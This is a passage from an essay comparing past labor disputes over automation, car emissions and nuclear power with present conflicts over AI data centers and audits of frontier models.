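The guarantee covered only men who were already fully registered, and only if new methods rather than a fall in trade reduced their hours. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* estimates that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million between 1960 and 1966. The fund therefore returned roughly 15% of the savings to the workers, who also received wage increases.

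Each side secured protection against the other. Employers could reduce their payments by up to $13,650 for each day of a prohibited work stoppage. The union kept the right to stop work over real hazards but pledged that "health and safety will not be used as a gimmick". The employers evidently suspected that some safety complaints were attempts to save jobs. AI companies could make the same accusation against a union that demands a human operator beside every automated system.

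In 1964, Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, whose members included Reuther and the head of IBM. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), recommended public jobs for people who could not find work, a minimum family income, better education and help with moving to a new area. The chairman wrote in a personal introduction that there should be "no thought of deliberately slowing down" technology. Unemployment had already fallen from 5.4% to about 4%, which made the problem seem less urgent, and Congress never enacted the minimum income or the job guarantee.

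Reuther wanted strict limits on car exhaust but supported adjusting to automation. These positions are consistent because a pension can replace much of a lost wage but cannot repair damaged lungs. Compensation would be even less adequate for a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, since there might be nobody left to pay or receive it. But workers who see AI mainly as a threat to their wages have good reason to bargain for money.

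### Is it jobs versus safety?

| Case | Who bore the risk | Who gained or kept jobs | Compensation | What labor did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, 1970s | Plant workers and the public | Construction crews and plant staff | No major program for crews if building stopped | Building trades backed new plants; miners and some industrial unions opposed them |
| Car emissions, 1967–1977 | Everyone who breathed the exhaust | Auto workers | Congress passed aid for workers displaced by environmental rules in 1972; Nixon vetoed it | The UAW backed a strict law, then sought delay |
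| Textile machinery, 1811–1816 | Skilled workers, through lost pay and work | Cheaper, less skilled workers | None | Broke machines and petitioned Parliament |
| West Coast docks, 1960 | Longshoremen, through lost work | Registered longshoremen kept income guarantees | $29 million fund | Accepted machinery in exchange for benefits |
| Automation commission, 1966 | Displaced workers | Workers with newly needed skills | Recommended, but largely not enacted | Union leaders supported adjustment |

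The threat to jobs explains much of this table, including the miners' opposition to nuclear power, but not why the UAW supported a strict exhaust law in the first place or why unions and environmentalists so often worked together. In 1973, for example, environmental groups supported a boycott of Shell when the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers went on strike over health and safety. Gibson finds that cooperation was more common than conflict at the national level between 1970 and 1985.

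Fred Rose, in *Coalitions across the Class Divide* (2000), attributes much of the conflict to class culture. Unions organize around their members' immediate interests, while middle-class movements tend to organize around general values, so each can misread the other's motives. A California building trades leader misread the Sierra Club this way in 1973, when, as Gibson recounts, he accused it of caring about grass and flowers but saying "to hell with human beings".

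In *Labor and the Environmental Movement* (2004), Brian Obach puts more weight on the legal and organizational limits on what unions can do. American labor law requires employers to bargain over wages and working conditions but generally lets them refuse to bargain over the pollution their products cause. A union that wants cleaner cars therefore has to use its political influence to get them, because it cannot easily win them in a contract. Obach also emphasizes people with ties to both movements, who can bring the two sides together.

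The threat of a shutdown explains the UAW's reversal between 1970 and 1973, when cooperation over car exhausts broke down. Culture and labor law changed too little in those years to explain it, though they better explain why cooperation is difficult in general. Logan and Nelkin argue that unions tend to take up broader social goals in recessions and focus on pay in good times. The auto workers did the opposite, perhaps because their employers could blame a particular safety rule for putting jobs at risk.

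Compensation might have kept the UAW on the environmentalists' side. The 1972 bill would have given workers displaced by environmental rules 78 weeks of unemployment pay and a year of help with housing. The Sierra Club continued to support such aid, but because Nixon vetoed the bill, nobody learned whether the offer would have made General Motors' warning less effective.

### Data centers and nuclear plants

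Data center construction most resembles nuclear plant construction. Both employ many construction workers, and the building trades have defended both kinds of project against neighbors and environmentalists. Senator Sanders's proposed moratorium also somewhat resembles Proposition 15, since it would stop construction until legislators had dealt with the dangers. Office workers are in a similar position to the coal miners, because data centers may help to replace them.

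In 1976, Californians rejected limits on nuclear power by two to one, but in November 2026, voters turned down nearly every data center on the ballot. Electricity prices may explain part of the contrast. The nuclear industry could warn that limits would raise them, whereas many voters now blame data centers for higher bills. The promise of construction jobs apparently did not outweigh that concern.

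A town that refuses a reactor protects itself from a plant that could contaminate the area, but a town that refuses a data center is no safer from a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen, because the developer can train the same model elsewhere. The electricians who maintain a data center also face nothing like Silkwood's exposure to plutonium, so their union has no comparable workplace reason to investigate the models inside.

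Legislators might reduce the conflict by borrowing from California's milder nuclear law. They could require developers to accept outside audits before using new data centers to train frontier models, but exempt sites already under construction. Electricians could then finish their current jobs. They might still worry about future jobs, but developers could protect those by accepting the audits.
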